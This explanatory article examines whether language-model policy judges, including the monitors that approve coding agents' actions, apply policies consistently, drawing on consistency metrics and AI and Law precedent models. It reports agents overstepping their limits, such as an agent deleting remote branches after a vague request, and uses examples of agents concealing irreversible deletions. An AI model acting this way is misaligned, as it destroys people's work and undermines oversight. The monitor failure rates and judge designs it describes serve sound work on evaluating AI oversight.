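# Can language model judges apply behavioral policies consistently across similar cases?

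## What does a language model policy judge do, and what counts as consistency?

A policy judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It receives a written policy and a record of some conduct, and returns a verdict on whether the conduct followed the policy. The conduct, called the case, may be a social media post, a chatbot's reply, a customer's refund request, or a trajectory, which is the recorded steps an AI agent took on a task. An agent is a model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send messages with little supervision. The verdict is usually one of two values, such as "allowed" or "violation", and often comes with a short explanation. Developers also call these systems graders, guard models, classifiers or reviewers, depending on the job.

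Suppose a company lets a coding agent work in its shared folders under the rule that it may delete only files that it created or that the user has named. A user asks the agent to free up disk space. The agent lists the project folder, finds a directory called april_results that a colleague filled, and issues a command to delete it. The judge receives the rule, the user's request and the agent's commands. It should return "violation" because the user named no files and the agent did not create the ones in that directory.

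Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the judge that supervises the company's coding agent, describes a real incident of this kind. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The judge would now block that action because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

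### Where policy judges work

Content moderation is the highest-volume use of language model policy judges. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had begun testing moderation tools built on language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company wants systems that apply its policies "more accurately and consistently across billions of pieces of content". People will still make high-impact decisions, such as those on final appeals against disabled accounts, according to the same post. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned to replace nine in ten for some types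 of content by the end of the year.

AI developers also use policy judges on their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document that describes how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested models against it with 596 short prompts covering 225 of its clauses. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a brief note on what compliance means in that scenario, and returns a score from 1 to 7 with a rationale. Each reply's final score is the median of five, and a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. By that measure, GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar outside audit of 16 models from six developers, with judges that returned true or false for each statement in a specification.

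A judge can review an agent's actions before they take effect. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a second model approves or denies each request to step outside the sandbox. In its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Anthropic made its equivalent, auto mode, the default on most of its subscription plans for Claude Code in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's judge stopped 89%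 of the same commands. A gap that large gives companies a strong reason to keep handing such decisions to judges.

### The policy is part of the input

Older moderation filters infer a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing a rule means retraining the filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model anyone can download, which takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A gaming forum can give it a rule about posts on cheating, and a review site can give it a rule about fake reviews, without retraining it. The bank Capital One has built a similar judge, described in *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which accepts a list of policies at run time and returns "compliance" or "violation" for each.

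This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. And because the policy text is part of the judge's input, editing a sentence may change the judge's behaviour even when the editor didn't mean to change the rule.

The judge also sees only part of the case. OpenAI's reviewer gets a compact transcript that includes the agent's tool outputs but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic removes the tool outputs and everything the agent wrote except its commands, so that the agent cannot persuade the judge, and keeps the user's messages. If two deletions differed only in what a tool had returned beforehand, Anthropic's judge would receive identical inputs and could not tell them apart. Any test of whether a judge treats similar cases alike therefore has to start from what the judge received.

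### Five properties that go by the name of consistency

People who call a judge consistent may mean several different things. The deletion case and a useless judge that answers "allowed" to everything can show how these meanings differ.

| Property | Test on the deletion case | A judge that always answers "allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Submit the identical rule and record again. The verdict should stay the same. | Passes every time |
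| Agreement between judges | Submit them to a different model. The two verdicts should match. | Matches whenever the other judge allows the action |
| Invariance | Rename the directory from april_results to may_results. The verdict should stay the same. | Passes every time |
| Directional sensitivity | Let the user name the directory in the request. The verdict should change from "violation" to "allowed". | Never changes its verdict |
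| Correctness | Compare the verdict with the right answer. | Right on every permitted action, wrong on every violation |

The useless judge has perfect repeatability and invariance, but it would have let the agent wipe out the colleague's results. It can also score well on agreement and correctness when violations are rare. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues measured approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it in real traffic, so a program that always printed "allowed" would match it 99.1% of the time.

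*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge by two probabilities: that its verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and that its verdict changes after an edit that should change it. A judge that never changes its verdict, which the paper likens to a "thermometer welded to a fixed reading", scores 1 and 0, while one that reverses its verdict after every edit scores 0 and 1. Both average one half, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting the two numbers separately. They also prove that neither number limits the other, because randomising a judge's answers separately on the two kinds of edit can produce any combination. Past work on making judges steadier therefore does not guarantee that they notice relevant changes.

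Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits should change the verdict. With the judges set to comparable steadiness, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Judging scientific claims differs from judging conduct, so the exact figures may not carry over to policy judges, but a gap that wide is a good reason to test them with both relevant and irrelevant edits.

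Tests of invariance and directional sensitivity need no answer key, because they compare the system's outputs with one another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) pointed this out when it introduced both kinds of test for language software. A company can therefore run them on a million unlabelled agent actions. Someone still has to decide which changes are relevant under the policy being tested. A switch from formal to casual wording is irrelevant to whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but it may determine the verdict under a policy about tone. The size of an edit does not show whether it is relevant. Under the rules in Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, a command that overwrites shared history, while a request to "force-push this branch" does. Researchers in AI and Law use the term "factors" for the recurring kinds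 of fact that favour one side of a decision.

A relevant change does not always change the correct verdict. If the agent had deleted two of the colleague's directories instead of one, the violation would be worse, but the verdict should stay the same. A directional test therefore checks that the verdict never moves in the wrong direction, such as to "allowed" when a violation gets worse, and that it moves in the right direction when a change crosses the policy's threshold.

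A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score student essays, found them "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". Each model had its own bias, and repeating the scoring only confirmed it. Similarly, Guo and Wolfe's median of five scores makes the verdict more stable, but if the grader is lenient, the median would be too. Accuracy on one set of cases is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. The guard model for agent behaviour described in *AdaGuard* (2026), which is different from Capital One's model of the same name, reached 89.3% accuracy on one collection of test cases and 71.8% on a second.

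Measuring correctness requires a reference answer. Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that its agent had actually attempted and that employees had either refused or flagged afterwards. Its judge let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it took the user's approval of an earlier, similar action to cover the new one, which is a mistake about which cases are alike.

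The reference answer is sometimes disputed. Under one statement in OpenAI's specification, models should help prevent imminent harm but offer only disclaimers and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked several models as non-compliant for giving CPR instructions, which could save a life. They attributed this to the judges reading a badly worded statement too narrowly, though a strict reader could defend the verdicts. Close calls are cases that the written policy does not clearly decide, or that a judge decides both ways when asked repeatedly. In these cases, it is easier to show that a judge is inconsistent than that it is wrong.

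### Counting changed verdicts

The basic measure of instability is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after one stated change to the policy or the case. The flip rate is misleading on its own because language models can return different answers to identical input, so some verdicts would have changed anyway. The rate at which a judge's verdicts differ on identical input is its repeat disagreement, which papers also call jitter or the noise floor.

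*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measures repeat disagreement by running each case three times with an identical prompt and counting how many of the three pairs of verdicts disagree. The runs use temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. A case with the verdicts "allowed", "allowed" and "violation" has two disagreeing pairs out of three. If 12 cases in 200 split this way and the rest are unanimous, 24 pairs out of 600 disagree, and repeat disagreement is 4%.

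If 18 of the 200 verdicts change when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning, the flip rate is 9%. Subtracting the repeat disagreement of 4% leaves an excess flip rate of 5 percentage points, the part caused by the rewording. A judge can have an excess of zero and still be inconsistent, for example if its verdicts change on 20% of identical repeats and on 20% of reworded ones.

Whether a high flip rate is bad depends on what changed. Every excess flip after a harmless rewording is a fault, but flips from "violation" to "allowed" are desirable when a strict policy is replaced with a lenient one. Weng and colleagues use both tests because a judge that ignored the policy altogether would easily pass the rewording test.

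### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement between two judges can be misleading, because judges that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose two judges see the same 100 cases and each flags 10 as violations, with 4 cases flagged by both. Each judge then flags 6 cases that the other allows, and both allow the remaining 84. They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 cases, so their raw agreement is 88%.

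If instead each judge had flagged 10% of the cases at random, both would have flagged a given case 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would have allowed it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judges fill:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two judges agree on 88% of cases, but their kappa is only about 0.33 because they often disagree about which cases to flag. At least one judge flagged 16 cases, and they agreed on only 4 of those. If one of them were replaced with the judge that always answers "allowed", raw agreement would rise to 90%, but chance agreement would also be 90%, so kappa would fall to 0. The correction is large in real data as well. *Reliability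 without Validity* (2026) puts the kappa of a judge with 85% agreement at about 0.48 on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot conversations.

When one verdict is very rare, a single case can change kappa sharply. If two judges each flag 2 cases in 100 and have none in common, raw agreement is 96% and kappa is −0.02, which means no agreement beyond chance. If they share one, raw agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.49, which indicates moderate agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are imbalanced by design, and kappa can be very low on such sets even when raters agree on nearly everything. In agent monitoring, a reviewer may deny only 7 requests in 720, so it is safest to read kappa alongside the counts that produced it.

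## How have AI and Law researchers described what makes two cases similar?

Testing whether a policy judge treats similar cases alike requires first deciding which cases are similar. Courts in common law countries such as the United States face the same problem, because they must follow certain past decisions when a similar dispute comes before them. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and Law, a field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, have written programs that compare new disputes with precedents, which are past cases together with their recorded decisions. These programs treat two cases as similar when the cases share facts that give a reason to decide them the same way.

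### Why shared wording is a poor test

Counting shared words, the easiest way to compare two cases, can miss differences that matter legally. In a dispute over a stolen trade secret, "the company adopted security measures" helps the company and "the company adopted no security measures" hurts it, though the two statements differ by only one word.

Two cases can also share a legally relevant fact when they are worded differently. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, had a language model write thousands of short passages about trade secrets. In one, a genetics company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. In another, which imitates a court complaint, a company has taken no steps to limit which employees can view its pricing process. The passages differ in industry, style and vocabulary, but they share the legally relevant fact that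 the company did not protect its secret.

Wording still carries information, since a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs could identify the relevant facts in Zhang and Ashley's passages almost perfectly. But the classifier had to learn from labelled examples which words mattered for each kind of fact. A plain comparison of two texts lacks that guidance, so cases can look alike because they share an industry or writing style, even when they have nothing relevant in common.

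### HYPO and the three-step argument

In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and his doctoral supervisor, Edwina Rissland, built HYPO, a program that argues about trade secret disputes under US law. In these disputes, a plaintiff accuses a defendant of wrongly taking or using confidential information, such as a design or a recipe. HYPO was the subject of Ashley's dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument* (1988). Ashley and Rissland wrote in *Compare and Contrast* (1987) that a decision-maker decides a case because of some facts and in spite of others. A precedent therefore shows both who won and which facts prevailed when they pointed in different directions.

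HYPO describes such facts with dimensions, which are kinds of facts that can strengthen or weaken a side's position by degrees. The dimension Disclose-Secrets, for example, applies when the plaintiff has told outsiders the alleged secret, and each additional outsider weakens the plaintiff's position. Under a rule against deleting other people's files, the number of directories that a coding agent deletes could be a dimension.

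Ashley and Rissland's main example comes from a real lawsuit in which Crown Industries accused a competitor, Kawneer, of copying its hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers. Crown had already sold the pack to five shops, so the dimension Disclose-Secrets applies. HYPO also identifies near misses, which are dimensions with some but not all of their preconditions met. One is Restricted-Disclose, which would help Crown if the outsiders who received the information had agreed to keep it confidential.

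The program then ranks its precedents by the dimensions they share with the new case. One precedent ranks above another if it shares every dimension that the other shares and at least one more. If each shares a dimension that the other does not, neither ranks higher, and each leads to a separate line of argument. The highest-ranked precedents are called "most on point". For Crown's case they included Midland-Ross and Yokana, both of which the defendant had won.

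HYPO turns this ranking into a three-step argument. First, the defendant cites the precedent Midland-Ross, in which the plaintiff disclosed its secrets to outsiders and lost, and argues that Crown should lose too. Next, Crown, the plaintiff, distinguishes Midland-Ross, which means arguing that a relevant difference is a reason not to follow it. The Midland-Ross plaintiff had told 100 outsiders, while Crown had told only five. Crown can also cite a counterexample, such as Data General, in which the plaintiff won despite telling 6,000 outsiders. Finally, the defendant rebuts by distinguishing Data General, because the outsiders in that case had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

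HYPO can also change the facts and run the argument again. If Crown's outsiders had agreed to confidentiality, Data General would share two dimensions with Crown's case and outrank both of the defendant's precedents. The program can thus identify a relevant change and which side it helps. A tester needs to know both before checking a policy judge for directional sensitivity.

The court in the real lawsuit also relied on Midland-Ross, but this is only one case, which Ashley and Rissland chose as an illustration. They designed HYPO to present the best arguments for each side rather than pick the winner, because they thought that legal disputes seldom have one right answer.

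### CATO and its 26 factors

Vincent Aleven, working with Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh, replaced dimensions with simpler factors in CATO, a program that teaches law students to argue from precedents. CATO describes each case as a set of factors, each of which favours one side and is either present or absent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists all 26 factors, 13 for each side. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, signed a nondisclosure agreement or made an identical product. It helps the defendant if competitors already knew the information or if the plaintiff revealed it in a public forum.

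The absence of a factor usually helps neither side. For example, a defendant gains no argument from having bribed nobody. Security measures are the one exception, so CATO has one factor for a plaintiff that took them and another for a plaintiff that took none. A plaintiff whose precautions were too weak to count in its favour may have neither.

The simplification leaves out differences of degree. Crown told its secrets to five outsiders and Midland-Ross told 100, but in CATO both cases would have the same factor, Secrets-Disclosed-Outsiders. The plaintiff could no longer distinguish Midland-Ross by the number of outsiders who knew.

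A program can still produce respectable arguments from sets of factors. In *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, Aleven and Ashley (1995) gave 17 first-semester law students exams before and after a short course. One group used a program called CATO with a human tutor, the other attended an ordinary class, and the two did about equally well. On the questions about making arguments, the groups averaged between 41% and 56% of the available marks, while CATO's own answers received 68% and 78%.

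### A dispute over a cocktail

*A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (Prakken, Wyner and colleagues, 2013) describes the 1987 case Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery. Tony Mason, a bartender, invented a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade that used Jack Daniel's whiskey, and he discussed it with a sales representative of the distillery. About a year later the distillery was preparing a national promotion for the drink, and Mason received nothing.

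*Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) shows how the facts of Mason's case become factors for or against him. The factors in his favour are that he had taken some measures to protect the recipe, no other tavern made the drink, and the representative knew that the recipe was a "secret formula". The factors against him are that he had revealed the recipe during negotiations and that a competitor could have discovered it by reverse engineering (examining a product to work out how to make it).

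Heng Zheng's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021) compares Mason's case with Yokana, a precedent that the defendant won, and American Precision, one that the plaintiff won.

| Factor | Favours | Mason | Yokana (defendant won) | American Precision (plaintiff won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | | |
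| F6: plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | | |
| F7: plaintiff's former employee brought development materials to the defendant | Plaintiff | | Yes | Yes |
| F10: plaintiff disclosed secrets to outsiders | Defendant | | Yes | |
| F15: plaintiff was the only maker of the product | Plaintiff | Yes | | |
| F16: competitors could reverse-engineer the information | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
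| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | | Yes |

The argument has the same three steps as in HYPO:

1. The distillery cites Yokana. In both cases competitors could reverse-engineer the information (F16), and the defendant won Yokana.
2. Mason distinguishes Yokana. He took security measures (F6), had a unique product (F15) and dealt with someone who knew the recipe was confidential (F21), none of which was true in Yokana. The plaintiff in Yokana had also disclosed its secrets to outsiders (F10). Mason then cites American Precision as a counterexample. It shares F16 with his case as Yokana does, but it also shares F21, so it is more on point, and the plaintiff won.
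3. The distillery distinguishes American Precision. Mason gave away his recipe in negotiations (F1), and no former employee of his brought development materials to the distillery (F7).

A difference between two cases counts as a distinction only if it gives a reason to decide the new case differently from the precedent. Mason's case differs from Yokana on six factors, but he can use only four of them. The other two, F1 and F7, make his position weaker than the losing plaintiff's in Yokana, so mentioning them would hurt him. Likewise, the distillery gains nothing by pointing out that Mason had security measures and a unique product while the plaintiff in American Precision did not.

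Law students often miss that a difference between two cases can strengthen the argument for following the precedent. In Desai and Ashley's sample lesson, a student defending the distillery tries to distinguish Boeing, a precedent that the plaintiff won, by arguing that Mason had a unique product and the distillery's drink was identical to his. The program's opposing lawyer replies that these facts make a decision for the plaintiff "warranted even more strongly" than in Boeing. Researchers later used the same idea in formal rules for when a precedent binds.

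The jury found for Mason but awarded him only one dollar. In the passage Bench-Capon quotes from its opinion, the court said that evidence that others could easily duplicate the recipe did not "in and of itself" prevent it from being a trade secret, and had to be weighed against the other evidence. The ease of duplication, which connected Mason's case with Yokana, was therefore relevant but did not settle the outcome.

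This kind of comparison is more useful than a similarity score for testing a policy judge, because it identifies particular facts that a tester can add or remove and shows which way each change should push the verdict.

### Emphasising and downplaying a difference

Two lawyers may agree that two cases differ but disagree about how much the difference matters. To model this, CATO arranges its factors in a hierarchy. The 26 factors are at the bottom, broader concerns such as whether the plaintiff adequately protected its information from the defendant are above them, and legal issues such as whether the information was a trade secret are at the top. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) uses this hierarchy to generate rival interpretations of the same difference.

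Bench-Capon works through an invented dispute in which the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees. The plaintiff cites a precedent in which the defendant used deception and lost. In both cases the plaintiff had taken security measures and had disclosed information to outsiders. The defendant distinguishes the precedent because the new case involved no deception. The plaintiff can downplay that difference by moving up the hierarchy of factors, where bribery and deception are both improper means of getting a secret, so the bribery can stand in for the missing deception. The closer two factors are in the hierarchy, the more persuasive the substitution.

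The hierarchy can also help a lawyer emphasise a difference. If the defendant had not used bribery, deception or any similar trick, its lawyer could describe the contrast more broadly by saying that the precedent involved improper means and the new case did not. Ashley and Aleven's program blocks an interpretation when other factors strongly contradict it, so a defendant who had paid a bribe could not credibly make this argument.

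The same reasoning applies to the coding agent's deletion rule. Suppose a recorded precedent allowed a deletion because the agent had created the file, and in a new case the user named the file instead. Either fact gives the agent permission under the rule, so the difference should not change the verdict. If neither fact were true in the new case, the difference would change the verdict.

Without a hierarchy of factors, a program can generate arguments that no lawyer would make. Bench-Capon examines a later method that can offset a factor with one from an unrelated part of the dispute. In the bribery example, the plaintiff can reply that the bribe cancels out the ease of reverse-engineering the product, even though a bribe has no bearing on whether the information was hard to discover. The method lists this reply beside the sensible ones, and the user has to work out which are good.

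### Issues and values

CATO used legal issues mainly to organise its explanations. Brüninghaus and Ashley then used them to predict who would win, in a system called Issue-Based Prediction. Its top layer consists of logical conditions, which require that the information be a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it for the plaintiff to win. The defendant must show that the information was not a trade secret, and the plaintiff must prove the misappropriation. To be a trade secret, the information must be valuable and its owner must have maintained its secrecy. Misappropriation requires either improper means or a breach of confidence. The program decides each of the lowest-level issues by comparing the case's factors with precedents, then uses the logical conditions to combine the answers into a prediction.

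Bench-Capon's version of this analysis groups the factors in Mason's case under three issues. On secrecy, the security measures and the unique product favour Mason, and no factor counts against him. On value, the security measures favour him, but the ease of reverse engineering counts against him. On whether there was a confidential relationship, the representative's knowledge that the recipe was secret favours Mason, but Mason's decision to reveal it counts against him.

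Two cases can then be similar on one issue and different on another. Mason and the plaintiff in the invented dispute both took security measures to protect information that competitors could reverse-engineer. Bench-Capon can use the decision for Mason as a precedent on that issue alone, even though the cases are not much alike overall, since Mason's involved a breach of confidence and the other involved a bribe. The difference between bribery and deception also stops mattering if the defendant does not contest the use of improper means. This gives lawyers more usable precedents and fewer irrelevant differences to argue over.

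Issues do not explain why security measures should outweigh the ease of reverse engineering. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, trace one explanation to Berman and Hafner, who proposed in 1993 linking each factor to the legal purposes it affects. Later researchers called these purposes values. Bench-Capon and Sartor built theories consisting of rules about factors, and used a ranking of values to determine which rules are preferred over others.

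Suppose that security measures matter because the law is meant to reward companies that protect their inventions, and that reverse engineering matters because the law is also meant to encourage open competition. The decision for Mason would then be a reason to rank the first value above the second. That ranking could guide a later case with different factors if the same two values conflicted. Researchers can compare rival theories by counting how many past decisions each one explains. People still have to decide which values to include and which factors promote them.

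### People had to choose and assign the factors

Experts did most of the difficult work before these programs compared any cases. They read the law and the decided cases, chose a list of factors, and read each case again to decide which factors it contained. Aleven and Ashley's description of CATO starts with a person who has already read the facts and selected the factors that apply. They acknowledge that real lawyers have no fixed list and can invent new terms for the facts that matter. The 1995 version of CATO contained no usable information about what its factors meant or why they mattered. The hierarchy later added legal reasons why each factor makes a difference.

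The higher levels of the hierarchy also depended on human choices. Aleven built CATO's hierarchy up from the factors, and Prakken and colleagues point out that other people could construct different ones. Bench-Capon changed an earlier arrangement by placing security measures under the value of the information as well as under secrecy. Without that change, the plaintiff in the bribery example would have nothing to weigh against the ease of reverse engineering and would lose on that issue. He defends the change by citing the court's reasoning in Mason, but another analyst could reasonably have kept the original arrangement.

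According to Santosh and colleagues, factor-based systems relied entirely on manual coding until Ashley and Brüninghaus combined issue-based prediction with SMILE, a program that tried to detect factors in the text of cases. Manual coding is expensive because it needs legal experts, and each new area of law needs a new list of factors. A company that wanted factors for its agent's deletion rule would have to write its own list and decide, for example, whether a user's approval of an earlier, similar deletion should count as a factor.

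Published analyses disagree about which factors are present in Mason's case. Prakken and colleagues list five, and Desai and Ashley add a sixth, that the distillery's drink was identical to Mason's. The products were also identical in Bryce, a precedent that the plaintiff won. If Mason's case has only the five factors, the distillery can distinguish Bryce by arguing that Mason lacks the strength of an identical product. The sixth factor removes that argument because it makes the identical product a similarity between the two cases.

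## When does a past decision bind the next one?

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides and leave the decision to a person. They are weak tests of consistency because a lawyer can nearly always find some difference between two cases. To call two verdicts inconsistent, a tester needs a rule for when the earlier one binds the later one.

The philosopher John Horty developed two such rules, the result model and the reason model. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) asked how past decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them "a degree of freedom in responding to fresh circumstances". In *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) connected the reason model to AI and Law research on factors. Both models represent a case as a set of factors, as in CATO, and an outcome. They differ in how much of a past decision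 binds later judges.

### The result model

In the result model, a precedent binds a new case that is at least as strong for the side that won. This is called the a fortiori ("with stronger reason") constraint. The new case must have every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. It may have extra factors for the winner or lack some of the loser's, because these differences only strengthen the case for the same result.

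Let W be the factors in a case that favour the side that won the precedent, and L the factors that favour the side that lost it. With ⊆ meaning "is contained in", the rule is:

precedent P binds new case N when W(P) ⊆ W(N) and L(N) ⊆ L(P)

The rule doesn't count factors, so a precedent doesn't bind a new case that has five extra factors for the earlier winner and one extra factor for the earlier loser. Horty and Bench-Capon point out that one factor can outweigh several, and that different analysts may describe the same facts as one factor or as three.

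### The reason model

Judges usually explain their decisions, and the result model ignores the explanation. In the reason model, each decision also includes a reason, R, which consists of some or all of the winner's factors. By giving that reason, the judge ranks it above all the loser's factors in the case put together. Later judges may not reverse the ranking. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives full definitions, which reduce to a test much like the earlier one:

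precedent P binds new case N when R(P) ⊆ W(N) and L(N) ⊆ L(P)

The reason model changes only the first half of the test, requiring the new case to share the winner's factors in the precedent's stated reason rather than all the winner's factors. A short reason therefore binds more cases than a long one. If the reason includes every factor that favoured the winner, the two tests are identical, so *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model.

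A stated reason constrains later decisions less than a strict rule does. Mullins imagines a court that let an airline refuse a passenger's crocodile because it was a safety or hygiene risk, even though the animal was on a leash or in a cage. Under a strict rule, airlines could refuse any animal that posed such a risk. In the reason model, a later court can still side with a passenger whose dog poses the same risk if it relies on something new, such as the dog being an assistance animal. It can't rely on the leash alone, because the first court decided that the risk outweighed the leash.

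### A file-deletion example

The same reasoning works for a policy judge that supervises a coding agent. A real policy would need a longer list of factors than the following example has.

Three factors favour "violation": the command is irreversible (v1), the user did not request the deletion (v2), and the agent concealed it (v3). Two favour "allowed": a backup exists (a1), and the agent disclosed the deletion to the user (a3). A case can involve both an irreversible command and a backup, since the backup may be old or incomplete.

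The record contains one precedent, with the factors {v1, v2, a1}. The judge returned "violation" and gave v1 (irreversibility) as its reason, which ranks v1 above a1 (the existence of a backup). The judge then receives three new cases.

| New case | Factors | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed deletion | v1, v2, v3, a1 | Must be "violation" | Must be "violation" |
| Disclosed deletion | v1, v2, a1, a3 | Either verdict | Either verdict |
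| Vague request | v1, a1 | Either verdict | Must be "violation" |

The concealed deletion involves every factor that counted against the agent in the precedent, plus concealment. The backup is still the only factor in the agent's favour. To allow the deletion, the judge would have to rank the backup above v1, v2 and v3 together, although in the precedent, v1 alone outweighed the backup.

The disclosed deletion has a factor for "allowed" that the precedent lacked, so the judge can either distinguish the precedent and allow the deletion or follow the precedent anyway. In the reason model, an "allowed" verdict has to cite the disclosure, alone or with the backup, because citing only the backup would reverse the earlier ranking.

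The reasons the judge cites for allowing the deletion constrain its later decisions. If it cites a3 alone, it ranks disclosure above v1 and v2 together. The judge would then have to let the next agent irreversibly delete files nobody asked it to delete, with no backup, as long as the agent told the user. If the judge had cited both a1 and a3, it could still decide that case either way. A company that keeps such a record should therefore want long, specific reasons for allowing dangerous actions.

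The result model and the reason model disagree about the case with the vague request. The user asked the agent to "tidy up", and the judge could not tell whether that covered the deletion, so it recorded neither a request nor the lack of one. In the precedent, the lack of a request counted towards "violation". This case is weaker without it, so under the result model the judge may decide either way. Under the reason model, the judge must decide "violation", because the earlier judge treated irreversibility as enough to outweigh a backup, whether or not the user had asked for the deletion.

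The absence of v2 doesn't prove that the user requested the deletion. A clear request would be a new factor for "allowed", say a2, and would let the judge distinguish the precedent. Mullins similarly warns in the airline example that a court with no information about a leash can't simply conclude that the animal was loose. Whoever writes the factor list has to decide for each factor whether its absence should be taken to mean that the opposite is true.

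### Consistent sets of decisions

Under the result model, a set of decisions is consistent if none of them goes against another that binds it. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* that this holds exactly when there is no possible case for which the precedents require both outcomes.

Under the reason model, a set of decisions is consistent if it never ranks one reason both above and below another. The model takes each ranking from a single decision and does not chain rankings together, so every contradiction is between two decisions with opposite verdicts. Two such decisions contradict each other exactly when each decision's reason is also present in the other case. For example, "violation because of v1" in the precedent contradicts "allowed because of a1" in the vague-request case, since v1 and a1 are present in both cases.

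### Searching a judge's log for contradictions

A program can apply these definitions to a policy judge's log once someone has recorded each case's factors. The result model is easier to start with because it needs only factors and verdicts. Van Woerkom and colleagues chose it because the data they studied had outcomes but no stated reasons.

For each pair of cases, the program checks whether one is at least as strong for "violation" as the other. If so, the pair is comparable. A comparable pair is contradictory if the judge allowed the stronger case and found a violation in the weaker one, or if the two cases have identical factors and different verdicts.

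Suppose that the log has these five entries:

| Entry | Factors | Verdict | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | v1, v2, a1 | Violation | v1 |
| B | v1, v2, v3, a1 | Allowed | a1 |
| C | v1, v2, a1, a3 | Allowed | a3 |
| D | v1, a1 | Allowed | a1 |
| E | v2, a3 | Allowed | a3 |

The five entries form ten pairs, of which five are comparable: A-B, A-C, A-D, B-C and B-D. C and D are not comparable because C has an extra factor for each side, the missing request and the disclosure, and nothing in the model determines which matters more. Only A and B contradict each other, since the judge allowed a deletion that the agent concealed but condemned an otherwise identical one that the agent did not conceal. The contradiction rate is therefore 20% of comparable pairs.

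Dividing by all ten pairs would halve the rate, and the distortion would be far larger in a realistic log. A log of 1,000 decisions contains 499,500 pairs. If 2,000 of those are comparable and 200 are contradictory, the judge contradicts itself in 10% of comparable pairs but only 0.04% of all pairs. A company could lower the second figure by logging more unrelated cases, without improving the judge. Adding factors to the list can also make a log look better, because two cases are then more likely to differ in both directions, which makes them not comparable. With enough factors, hardly any pairs are comparable and the log can look flawless. The rate should therefore be reported with the number of comparable pairs.

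The stated reasons show a second contradiction, between A and D, because irreversibility outweighs the backup in one and the backup outweighs irreversibility in the other. The reasons also connect entries that can't be compared under the result model. For example, the reason given in C requires the "allowed" verdict in E. An audit under the reason model therefore covers different pairs, so its rate can't be compared with the rate from the first audit.

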